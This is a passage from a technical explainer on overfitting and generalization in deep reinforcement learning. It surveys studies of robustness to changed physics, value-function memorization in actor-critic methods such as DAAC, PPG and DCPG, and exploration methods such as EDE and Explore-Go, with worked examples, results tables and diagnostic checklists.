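|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In other tasks, the researchers changed the length and mass of a pole, or the weight of a car and the force that pushes it. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes. The researchers counted successes, such as walking 20 metres, instead of adding up rewards, because a heavier robot uses more energy and so earns less reward even if it walks equally well.

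The experiments compared plain A2C and PPO with two specialized methods that build on them. EPOpt trains mainly on the worst episodes, here the lowest-scoring tenth. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for several episodes with the same physics, so it can infer what kind of body it has. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks, with A2C, PPO and EPOpt using networks without memory.

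| Method | Fixed | Inside the range | Outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

The first column covers agents trained and tested on the fixed version, and the second covers agents trained and tested on the random version. The third is the geometric mean of results from three harder tests, in which agents trained on the fixed version were tested on the random and extreme versions, and agents trained on the random version were tested on the extreme one.

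Packer and colleagues conclude that the plain methods generalized better than the specialized ones, which is true in most rows of their results table. However, EPOpt with PPO had the highest success rate inside the training range and beat plain PPO outside it. Its gains came on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the three tasks with continuous actions. The other specialized agents often failed to learn even the fixed task, so their low scores outside it are weak evidence about generalization.

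The second column doesn't test for memorization either, because these agents trained with a new body in every episode. Such a test would need to train agents on a limited set of bodies, say 20 combinations of power, density and friction, and then test them on held-out bodies from the same range.

### When the right action changes

Researchers disagree on whether the term "overfitting" covers failures under changed physics. *Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy* (2025) applies it to policies that become unreliable after such a change. Zhang and colleagues treat these failures separately, as a problem of out-of-task generalization.

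The objection to calling it overfitting is that the best action itself may have changed. Suppose an arm has to hold a weight of mass m at the end of a light rod of length l. The torque it needs is

τ = m · g · l · sin θ

where g is the strength of gravity and θ is the rod's angle from hanging straight down. With a rod one metre long held out horizontally, a 1-kilogram weight needs 9.8 newton metres and a 1.5-kilogram weight needs 14.7. The angle and speed are the same in both cases. A policy that sees only those two numbers can't give both answers, however well it has learned. A policy with memory could estimate the mass from how the arm has just moved, but only if training gave it a reason to.

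If the observation contains the full state and the dynamics stay the same, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the episode began. A failure from a new starting state is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the policy than a failure under changed dynamics, provided that recovery is possible and training gave the agent a chance to learn it.

For changed physics, a comparison agent can help. Let π₀ be the policy trained under the usual physics c₀, and let π₁ be one trained in the same way under the changed physics c₁. The drop in return then splits into two parts:

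G(π₀, c₀) − G(π₀, c₁) = [G(π₀, c₀) − G(π₁, c₁)] + [G(π₁, c₁) − G(π₀, c₁)]

The first bracket shows roughly how much harder the task has become. The second is what π₀ loses by not having trained under the new physics. Some of that loss may be unavoidable for any single policy. Training a third agent on both kinds of physics, with no input identifying which one is in use, helps check this. If that agent does well under both, one policy is enough for both.

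In Packer and colleagues' experiments with Hopper, plain PPO succeeded in 85.5 per cent of episodes on the fixed version, but in only 39.7 per cent when trained and tested on the random version. EPOpt with PPO, using the same kind of network, succeeded in 80.8 per cent of episodes on the random version, although its results varied widely between runs. A single policy could therefore control most of the range of bodies, but plain PPO had failed to find it.

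Policies trained to handle varied dynamics may sacrifice speed. In videos of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Packer and colleagues noticed that agents trained on varied bodies leaned further forward, and some took shorter, stiffer steps. This made them slower but harder to knock over. A longer stride is reasonable for an agent whose body never changes, so doing worse than the robust agent under new physics does not prove that an agent memorized its training environment.

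### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested agents from changed starting states in Overcooked, a two-dimensional cooking game. PPO agents learned to make and serve soup in kitchens whose counters were empty at the start. For the test, Wang and Liu made up to three small changes before play began, such as putting an onion or a dish on a counter. The agents' usual actions would mostly still have worked, and every altered kitchen could have come about in normal play. This design carries over well to robot simulators.

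The researchers picked the changes either at random or with an algorithm that looked for the most disruptive ones. These are the scores averaged over six kitchen layouts:

| Training | Usual start | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with extra practice | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which first trains the agent to behave in altered kitchens much as it did in the original one, and then lets it practise there. With random changes, the standard agents lost 88 per cent of their score, while agents trained from varied starts lost about half. Training included only about ten altered starts, which may be one reason the problem persisted. The difference between the last two columns also matters to evaluators, because a test with random changes can miss the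 worst failures.

Results on sensor noise agree with the Thrower experiment. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, added noise to the observations or actions of PPO agents on HalfCheetah. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when it appeared only during testing. Agents trained with noise did better, so part of the loss came from not having trained with it rather than from missing information.

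*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. Its main experiment tested 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms under 220 altered conditions, changing one factor at a time. For three walking and running robots, it multiplied gravity, body shape or motor strength by factors ranging in steps from 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.6 and 1.4. Both groups of algorithms did worse as the changes grew, and the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the largest, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert play.

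This seems to contradict Packer and colleagues, but the two studies classify methods differently. Chen and colleagues count domain randomization, which draws new physical parameters for each training episode, as a robust method. Packer and colleagues also drew new parameters for each episode when they trained A2C and PPO on the random version, but they counted these as plain methods. In the newer study, domain randomization combined with a standard algorithm did best among online methods under changed dynamics. Both studies therefore support training with varied physical parameters.

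Chen and colleagues also found that methods did not reliably do best on the kind of change they were designed for. Combined changes lowered scores more than any single change. In a Hopper test that combined altered friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions, the two strongest robust algorithms fell below half their normal scores. Delaying actions by 8 to 16 milliseconds, with no other change, lowered the score by about two thirds.

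### Running the tests in order

These results suggest a sequence for testing a control policy:

1. Freeze the policy and measure the ordinary generalization gap, using about 100 held-out seeds.
2. Vary the start. Widen the range of starting positions and speeds a little at a time, then try pushes or turns in the middle of an episode. Leave out starts from which no agent could recover.
3. Return to the usual starts and vary one physical parameter at a time, for example from 0.6 to 1.4 times its usual value in steps of 0.1.
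4. Restore the physics and add sensor noise in increasing amounts. Scale the noise to the normal variation of each sensor, because a fixed amount can swamp one reading and barely affect another.
5. Plot the mean return against the size of each change, with a separate line for each factor. Mark the range that training covered, and add the returns of a random policy and of an agent trained under the changed condition.

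Testing starts with changes to the starting state because failures there are the easiest to interpret. Changing one factor at a time shows which factors the policy is sensitive to, and combinations can be tested once the separate effects are known. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, supports both single and combined changes, with separate controls for gravity, friction and each hand's initial pose.

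Tests should vary physical parameters in both directions, since a change can make a task easier. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, plain PPO succeeded in 84 per cent of episodes inside the training range but scored 90 per cent on the measure for conditions outside it. Packer and colleagues traced this to the extreme version of the task, which included many cars with a very strong push. An average over all the extreme settings would have hidden any poor results for cars with a weak push.

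The zero setting of a noise test may also differ from the training environment. *MSK-Bench* (2026), which tests the control of simulated muscles and bones, has some noise in its training environment, so it reports success there separately from success at the zero setting. If an evaluator treats the two as the same, the first change in success on the noise plot may reflect a difference between simulators rather than the policy's response to noise.

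An evaluator who measures only return can also miss a failure. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered physics. Two methods each succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but one kept joint strain within its limit in 84 per cent of episodes and the other never did. For a policy that will run on a real robot, the evaluator should plot joint strain or falls alongside return.

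## Checking whether the value function is what memorizes

Actor-critic agents that learn from images usually compute the policy and the value function with one shared network, so the policy can use anything the value function has memorized. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that this sharing is a cause of overfitting.

### Two levels that start alike

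Their example comes from Ninja, a platform game in Procgen where the goal is always to the right. Two levels start with the same arrangement of player, platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other blue. The best first move is the same in both. A PPO agent finished the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with discounting, the starting state has a higher value in the first level.

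A larger difference makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10, the discount is 0.99 per step, and the levels take 50 and 200 steps. Their starting values are

10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.05 and 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.34

A critic learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions. If it can't distinguish the two levels, its best prediction is the average, 3.69, which leaves a mean squared error of about 5.5. It can remove this error by using the background colour to identify the level. The policy doesn't need the colour, because the first move is the same in both levels. But in a shared network, training the critic builds features that identify the level, and the policy can come to depend on them. On a new level, those features may be useless or misleading.

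The pressure to memorize is weaker in Procgen, where the discount factor is usually 0.999 and the two Ninja levels would be worth 9.76 and 9.51. Agents also fail more often on some levels than on others, which adds to the differences in value. The argument also depends on the agent seeing only part of the level. If the first screen shows a whole maze, a critic can estimate the distance to the goal without having trained on that maze.

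Raileanu and Fergus plotted the values that PPO predicted during an episode of Ninja. With 200 training levels, the prediction rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal, although early screens don't show how far away the goal is. With 10,000 training levels, the predictions no longer rose in a straight line and were less accurate, but the agent played new levels better.

They found the same pattern when they trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, agents with larger value errors at the end of training scored higher on new levels. This is surprising because a more accurate value function usually helps in a single environment.

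The correlation between value prediction error and performance on new levels is weak evidence about the cause. Adding training levels improves performance on new levels and also makes values harder to predict, so both would rise even if the critic had no effect on the policy's features. A better test keeps the training levels fixed and changes only how the critic and the policy learn.

### Separate networks and advantages

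The obvious remedy is to give the policy and the value function separate networks, but Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that PPO then learned much worse on Procgen. With separate networks, the policy network has to learn to process images from its own noisy updates, without the steadier signal that the value loss provides.

Raileanu and Fergus replaced that signal with another, the advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

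A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V(s) is the value of the state. In the example above, standing still for one step delays the reward by one step, so its advantage is −0.01 × V(s), or about −0.061 in the short level and −0.013 in the long one. The starting values differ by 4.71, but the advantages differ by less than 0.05. Recognizing the level can therefore reduce a network's prediction error much less when it predicts advantages than when it predicts values.

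Their algorithm, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), repeats three steps:

1. Play with the current policy, and use the value network to estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. Train the policy network on this data once. Its objective is PPO's usual one, minus 0.25 times the squared error of its own advantage predictions.
3. Train the separate value network on the same data nine times.

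The estimates in step 1 come from the critic's prediction error at each time step, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward. The advantage estimate adds up this error and the later ones, giving less weight to errors further in the future.

A second version, IDAAC (the I stands for invariant), also trains the policy network to produce features that don't reveal how far through the episode the agent is. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives these features for two frames from the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network scores better when the discriminator can't determine the order. Features that don't reveal the order of frames can't reveal how many steps remain, which is the information about a level that a critic needs. Raileanu and Fergus expect this to help most in games with a goal to reach, levels of different lengths and a limited view.

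They acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps. One difficulty is that in the worked example, the advantage of standing still is about 4.5 times larger in the short level than in the long one, the same ratio as the values, so the advantages still contain some information about the level. For the two Ninja levels with a discount of 0.999, however, the advantages are almost equal. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) nevertheless adopts DAAC because of the original argument.

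### Training the policy and the critic at different times

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) does the two kinds of training in separate phases. In the policy phase, the agent completes 32 rounds of play and PPO updates, with separate networks for the policy and the value function. In the auxiliary phase, it trains six times on all the data from those rounds. An extra output on the policy network learns to predict values, which improves the network's features. A penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were.

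Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to solve problems that arise when a policy and a critic share a network, not to prevent memorization. An update that helps one can damage the other, which they call interference. Sharing also forces both to train on the same data equally often, although the critic benefits from more repetition. In their experiments, one pass over each round's data was nearly always enough for the policy.

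*PPG Reloaded* (2023) challenges part of this explanation. It reports that PPG works just as well with little repetition for the critic and frequent auxiliary phases, as long as the penalty on policy changes is strong enough and the data are diverse.

In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) went back to a single shared network. Their method, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy learns while a penalty discourages changes to the value predictions. In the auxiliary phase, the critic learns from a much larger store of data while a penalty discourages changes to the policy. The critic's predictions lag behind the improving policy, so they are too low early in training, but in most games they catch up later.

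Moon and colleagues had first tried restraining the critic directly. They trained PPG on 200 levels and gave its critic either a lower discount or a penalty on large predictions. Each change raised PPG's average score by about 10 percentage points on both training and new levels. The correlation with value error lacked this kind of fixed-level test, and the result supports the view that a critic can fit its data too closely. But the rise in training scores suggests that the restraint improved learning in general. The restrained critics' predictions also stopped short of the true values, so Moon and colleagues preferred a delay that wears off.

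### Results on Procgen

Both groups used Procgen's easy setting, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game. The table gives average scores, scaled so that PPO scores 100 on training levels and 100 on new levels, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give the generalization gap. DrAC is the image-alteration method described earlier, with the alteration chosen automatically. DDCPG is DCPG with an extra task that trains the network to detect whether a state, an action and a next state come from the same transition.

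| Method | Raileanu and Fergus, training | Raileanu and Fergus, new | Moon and colleagues, training | Moon and colleagues, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 102.6 | 120.7 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.9 | 130.0 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |
| DCPG | | | 148.9 | 184.5 |
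| DDCPG | | | 152.7 | 202.2 |

In the first study, DAAC beat PPG on new levels even though PPG did better in training, as expected from the argument about level identity. Hiding the order of frames added almost nothing. In the second study, PPG did much better than DAAC both in training and on new levels.

The settings may explain the disagreement. Moon and colleagues had to change some of DAAC's settings from game to game to reproduce the published scores, so they used the best single group of settings for their comparison. Raileanu and Fergus say their own results came from one group of settings. More than half of the difference in DAAC's average score between the two studies comes from the game Plunder, where DAAC scored 20.7 on new levels in Raileanu and Fergus's study and 5.6 in Moon and colleagues' study.

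DAAC's effect also varied between games. On Maze in the first study, the gap was 3.6 with PPO and 1.1 with DAAC, but only because DAAC's training score was lower (6.6, compared with 9.1 for PPO). Both scored 5.5 on new levels. On BigFish, DAAC raised the score on new levels from PPO's 3.7 to 17.8.

### How value learning shapes the network

Critics usually use temporal-difference learning, which moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues show in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* why this can encourage memorization.

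They start with a value function stored as a table and split it into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number λ. If λ is close to 1, the pattern changes little from one state to the next, and if λ is negative, it tends to swing back and forth. After training for time t, the remaining error in a pattern is proportional to

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

With γ = 0.99, the rate 1 − γλ is 0.01 for the smooth pattern (λ = 1) and 1.99 for the jagged one (λ = −1), so the critic learns the jagged pattern about 200 times as fast. If it learned from complete returns instead, every pattern would improve at the same rate. A neural network trained on early temporal-difference targets has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states before it learns the broad shape of the value function, and this can teach it to treat each state separately.

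Lyle and colleagues measured this in trained agents by updating a network on one state at a time and recording how its outputs changed at many others. They arranged the changes in a matrix and calculated its approximate rank. The rank is low when an update affects many states in a similar way, and high when the network behaves more like a lookup table. On Procgen games with ten training levels, the matrix for DAAC's separate critic had a higher rank than those for the policy networks, at least early in training.

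Moon and colleagues used a related measure, stiffness, which is the cosine of the angle between the value-loss gradients for two states. When stiffness is high, an update that improves the prediction for one state tends to improve the other. In most games, the average stiffness of PPG's critic fell as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200. DCPG's critic had consistently higher stiffness than PPG's in 12 of the 16 games. Moon and colleagues interpret low stiffness as memorization, but it could also occur because values in different levels have less in common.

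Neither measure directly tests play on new levels. Lyle and colleagues therefore took trained PPO agents and taught a new network to imitate each agent's policy, using only states that agent had visited. The copies scored higher than the originals on new levels of several games, including BigFish and Climber. The copies had no additional levels to learn from, so something about the original training must have hurt generalization. The two candidates are value learning and the fact that a reinforcement learning agent's targets keep changing as it learns, whereas the copies imitated a fixed policy.

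### What the two networks encode

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, directly estimated how much information trained networks' features contain about which Procgen level the agent is in. They used the mutual information between the features and the level. When they gave PPO's actor and critic separate networks, this information fell by 20 per cent in the actor and rose by 35 per cent in the critic, compared with the shared network.

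They illustrate the difference with a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. Deciding whether to accept a part requires only detecting whether it is defective, while predicting the robot's return requires the number of parts left, which depends on the level, so features that are ideal for one task can be useless for the other.

Separated PPO outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the larger total size of separate networks doesn't explain their benefit. In the PPG paper, however, separate networks performed poorly. One possible reason for the difference is that Garcin and colleagues trained the critic nine times on each batch and the actor only once.

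The results for three algorithms complicate the picture. The table shows what percentage of the level information in the agent's observations survives in its features:

| Algorithm | Shared network | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2 | 52.3 | 88.4 |
| PPG | 70.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| DCPG | 77.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 |

PPG and DCPG generalize better than PPO, yet their actors retain more information about the level. Garcin and colleagues suggest that generalization depends on the kind of value information that reaches the actor. PPG and DCPG learn values from large, varied batches, which favour features that predict value in many levels over those that predict it in only one.

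They also prove a version of Bertran and colleagues' bound that uses the actor's features instead of the whole policy. If the features contained no information about the level, the expected gap could not be positive. But the bound is only an upper limit, so an actor with more information about the level can still have a smaller gap. Some of this information is also unavoidable. If one level has more defective parts than another, even a perfect inspector's features will contain some information about the level.

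### Level identity or interference

Separating the policy and value networks could help because it keeps information about level identity out of the policy, or because it stops the policy and value losses from interfering with each other. If the first explanation is right, the benefit should be greatest with few training levels. If the second is right, separation should also speed up learning when every episode uses a new level.

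Raileanu and Fergus tried to tell these explanations apart by altering DAAC. In one version, the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, while a separate value network still guided the policy updates. This version did worse than DAAC on new levels in most games. They conclude that DAAC's gains aren't merely due to a better critic or less interference. The comparison shows that predicting advantages is a better extra task than predicting values, but it doesn't rule out interference, because the altered policy network was still learning values and actions at the same time.

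Other results support the interference explanation. Cobbe and colleagues built a version of PPG with one shared network and blocked the value loss from changing the shared layers during the policy phase. It learned almost as well as the version with two networks. The winning entry in the 2020 Procgen competition, which used PPG, beat the PPO baseline by about as much with unlimited levels, where there is no fixed set to memorize, as with 200. However, that entry also included changes other than PPG.

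In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic an index number identifying the current level, but withheld it from the policy. On 600 unseen levels per game, the average normalized return across Procgen rose by 21.2 per cent with one design and by 40.8 per cent with another, in which the critic had multiple output heads.

Memorization by the critic can be useful, as long as the policy doesn't come to rely on it. In the worked example, a critic that can't identify the level predicts 3.69 at the start of both levels. In the short level, an agent that wastes ten steps still earns a discounted return of 5.47, so the update encourages its mistakes. In the long level, perfect play earns 1.34, so the update discourages it. These errors cancel out on average for a fixed policy, but the policy changes after every batch, and the errors can send it in the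 wrong direction for a long time. A critic that can identify the level avoids these errors.

The experiments suggest that level identity is part of the problem in ordinary PPO but can't explain all the gains from separation. A cleaner test would train three kinds of PPO agent on the same levels with the same shared network. The first would learn values as usual. The second would learn values with each level's average subtracted, which removes much of the reason to identify the level but still lets the value loss change the shared layers. The third would keep the value loss from changing those layers. If the second agent generalized about as well as the third, level identity would be the main problem. If only the third improved, interference from the value loss would be the better explanation.

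### Running the check on an agent

A practitioner can test for level identity without retraining the agent:

1. Freeze the agent, play several episodes on each training level, and save the features from the last layer before the policy and value outputs, along with the level's seed. If the networks are separate, save both sets.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the seed from the features. Test it on episodes it hasn't seen, because neighbouring frames from one episode are nearly identical. With 200 equally common levels, guessing is right 0.5 per cent of the time.
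3. Repeat this with features from an untrained network, to see how much level information survives without any learning.
4. Compare the critic's predictions at the start of each episode with the discounted returns the agent goes on to collect, on both training and held-out levels. If the opening screen gives little away, a strong correlation on training levels and none on held-out levels suggests that the critic recognizes its training levels.
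5. Train a comparison agent with separate networks on the same levels, and compare both agents' training and held-out returns.

Garcin and colleagues estimated mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method instead of using a classifier, with 4,096 time steps per agent. A classifier is easier to interpret, but either method shows only that the information is present, not that the policy uses it, so the last step is necessary. For example, PPG's actor would look worse than PPO's on the classifier test, even though it plays better on new levels.

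If the actor and critic are separate networks and only the critic identifies the level, the critic's features probably don't limit generalization. If the actor also identifies it, something other than the value function may be causing the policy to memorize. For example, the recognizer in the three-by-three mazes had no value function, but it memorized routes because following them was faster than searching.

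To check for interference in a shared network, a practitioner can calculate the gradients of the policy loss and the value loss with respect to the shared layers and measure the angle between them. Gradients that often point in opposing directions suggest that the losses are competing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a dominant value loss can leave features that are poor for choosing actions, and that a dominant policy loss can make the critic inaccurate and training unstable.

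DCPG is a reasonable remedy to try first, since it had the better scores in the direct comparison and needs only one network. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, PPG with separate networks ran four to six times slower than shared PPO. None of these methods applies directly to DQN, which has no separate policy to protect. For DQN, it is more practical to train a fresh network to copy the finished agent, as Lyle and colleagues did. On Atari games, the copies chose more consistent actions when the researchers added noise to the screen.

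## Checking whether the agent explored enough

An agent can learn only from the states it visits. Once it finds a route that earns a high return, it keeps taking that route and rarely visits other states. State coverage is how much of the reachable state space the agent has visited in training. Low coverage doesn't hurt the training score, because the agent never needs the states it missed, but a new level may put it in one of them. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that low coverage is a major reason agents fail on new levels, and that most earlier work had looked only at what networks learn to represent.

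### A new start in a small grid

The paper's first example has no neural network. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a five-by-five grid. In training it always starts in the corner (0, 0), and the goal is at (4, 0), at the other end of the same edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, every other step gives −0.04, and the episode stops after 250 steps. In the test the agent starts at (0, 4), diagonally opposite the goal.

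The best training route takes four moves and earns 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. The best route from the test corner takes eight moves and earns 1.72. An agent that never finds the goal scores −10.

The agent keeps a table with one value for each action in each cell. It updates the table by Q-learning, the rule on which DQN is based:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward and s′ is the next cell. With γ = 0.9, the last move before the goal is worth 2, the move before that is worth −0.04 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.76, and the first move of the training route is worth about 1.35. Each update passes these values back by only one cell, and only if the agent visits that cell. An agent that settles on the route along the edge soon has good values for the four cells it uses. The best move from the test corner is worth about 0.75, but its entry in the table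 may have barely changed since the start of training. In the test the agent always picks the action with the highest entry, so it can move back and forth between two cells until time runs out.

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. With an upper confidence bound (UCB), it takes the action with the highest value of

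Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that cell, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps drawing the agent towards actions it has neglected.

Both agents learned the best training route. Over 100 runs, the UCB agent also reliably found the best route from the test corner. The ε-greedy agent did much worse there and varied widely between runs, even with its best setting, ε = 0.9, which makes nine in ten actions random. Taking many random actions therefore worked much less well than keeping track of what the agent hadn't tried.

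Besides coverage, how the agent learned also mattered. Two methods used simple exploration but learned from whole episodes instead of one step at a time. They did better than ε-greedy Q-learning but worse than UCB. A single good episode updates every state along the way, so remote cells need fewer visits.

The grid also differs from Procgen because the agent could have walked to the test corner during training, whereas a new Procgen level contains screens that the agent could never reach by exploring the training levels. Jiang and colleagues reply that the states the agent explores need only be similar to those in the new level. In a simplified version of BigFish, a game in which the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones, the agent learns to swim up because the nearest small fish is above it. On that level, swimming up also avoids the big fish, so the two behaviors look the same.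 An agent that has also tried other routes, and met the big fish from several directions, has a better chance when a new level puts the big fish overhead.

### Exploring where value estimates disagree

Counting visits is little use when almost every screen is new. Jiang and colleagues therefore built EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble) for Procgen. Its network has five sets of outputs on top of shared image-processing layers. Each set learns from different samples of the agent's experience and predicts 200 quantiles for every action, which describe the range of returns that could follow.

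If the five sets disagree, the agent probably needs more data about that action. If they agree on a wide range, the outcome may be uncertain for a reason that practice can't remove, such as similar screens having different values in different levels, which also causes critics to overfit. EDE explores only where there is disagreement:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + φₖ σ(s, a)]

Here σ² is the variance between the five sets, averaged over the quantiles. The agent plays 64 copies of the game at once, and the weight φₖ ranges from about 18 in one copy to 0.5 in another. The agent therefore keeps exploring in some copies after it has settled on a good route in others.

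With 200 training levels, EDE's median score on new levels across Procgen was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. On Dodgeball it scored 13.3 on new levels, compared with 1.6 for PPO and 4.2 for the best of the other methods.

These gains don't show that coverage reduced overfitting, because the training scores rose as well. EDE scored 15.9 on Dodgeball's training levels, where PPO scored 5.3, so it may have just learned the game better. Jiang and colleagues accept that both explanations could be true. In Crafter, a survival game, EDE's exploration raised the score of a Rainbow agent from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so the agent had no fixed set of levels to memorize, and the improvement must have come from learning the game better.

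EDE also did badly in some games. On Miner it scored only 1.1 even in training. On Heist its training score of 7.2 was about the same as PPO's, but it scored 1.5 on new levels, about half of what Keshari measured for random play. More exploration in training did not prevent severe overfitting on Heist.

### Habits that depend on the usual route

Visiting many states early in training isn't always enough, because a network can lose what it has learned. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes one way this can happen, called policy confounding. By always acting the same way, the agent creates a correlation between two otherwise unrelated things, then comes to rely on it.

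In their Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The right goal earns 1, the wrong one costs 1, and each step costs 0.1. The agent can remember what it has seen. A trained agent goes up at once if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows a separate path to each goal. From then on it no longer needs the signal, because its position gives the same information:

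P(green signal | upper path) = 1 for the trained policy, but ½ for an agent that moves at random.

For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that relies on position alone will then go to the wrong goal. The goals and the signal are the same as in training, when the agent could have crossed between the paths by itself.

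PPO's return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once the agent committed to its two routes. DQN's return stayed high. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes steps taken by its earlier policies. When the researchers cut the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN developed the same problem. Keeping 10 per cent of DQN's actions random prevented it, as did replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones in PPO's case.

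Random actions did not always work, however. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end, but its observation doesn't show whether it has the key. In training it always passes the key first, so it learns to act as if it has the key whenever it is near the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key. PPO agents still made this mistake with 20% random actions, perhaps because such actions rarely bring an agent to the door without the key.

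All of these environments are small grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which examines the role of the advantage function in the problem, cites five other studies as evidence that it occurs, including Machado and colleagues' work on sticky actions. An agent with such a habit can fail even in the level it trained on, and it has not memorized a particular level.

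### Exploring before each training episode

Weltevrede and colleagues broaden an agent's experience with the early exploration described earlier, which they call Explore-Go. After exploring, the agent pursues the reward from wherever it ends up. This resembles training simulated robots from a wider range of starting poses, except that nobody has to choose the poses.

They distinguish new levels that start in a state the agent could have reached in training from those that don't. Exploration helps directly with reachable levels because the agent can practise in the same states, as in the five-by-five grid. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), argues that the intuition of Jiang and colleagues applies mainly to reachable levels. Exploration can help only indirectly with unreachable levels. The extra states can break a misleading link, such as the one between background colour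 and the right action, and so act as a form of data augmentation.

Extra states can also do harm if the agent learns the wrong values for them. In Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal through doorways, Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's replay buffer. The training return hardly changed and the return on new levels rose slightly, but the average error in the value estimates also rose. A random move can lead to a state where the agent has never learned what to do next, which makes the learning target unreliable.

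Explore-Go kept the value error low and generalized much better over 20 runs. Weltevrede and colleagues say this result does not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Their gains with other algorithms, including PPO, came mostly in tasks where the agent must reach a particular state.

### Why a visible level can behave like a hidden one

Even an agent that has visited every state of its training levels can't be sure how to play a new one. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this uncertainty changes the problem. Many possible environments are consistent with the training levels D but differ on new levels. From the agent's point of view, a test episode takes place in one of these environments, M, and nothing on the screen identifies which. The expected return in the test is therefore

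J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

This is the return in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the agent can't see the whole state. The paper calls it the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge, not from information missing from its observations.

In the clothing game described at the beginning, for example, the agent loses a point for each wrong guess and has at most 20 guesses. Suppose that, given what the agent learned in training, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.7, a coat with probability 0.2 and a dress with probability 0.1. The agent knows the label of each training picture, so every strategy in the table gets those pictures right on the first guess.

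| Strategy | Training picture | New picture |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most likely label | 0 | 0.3 × (−20) = −6 |
| Guess at random, in the best proportions | 0 | about −1.6 |
| Try the labels in order of likelihood | 0 | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.4 |

(The best proportions for random guessing are the square roots of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.)

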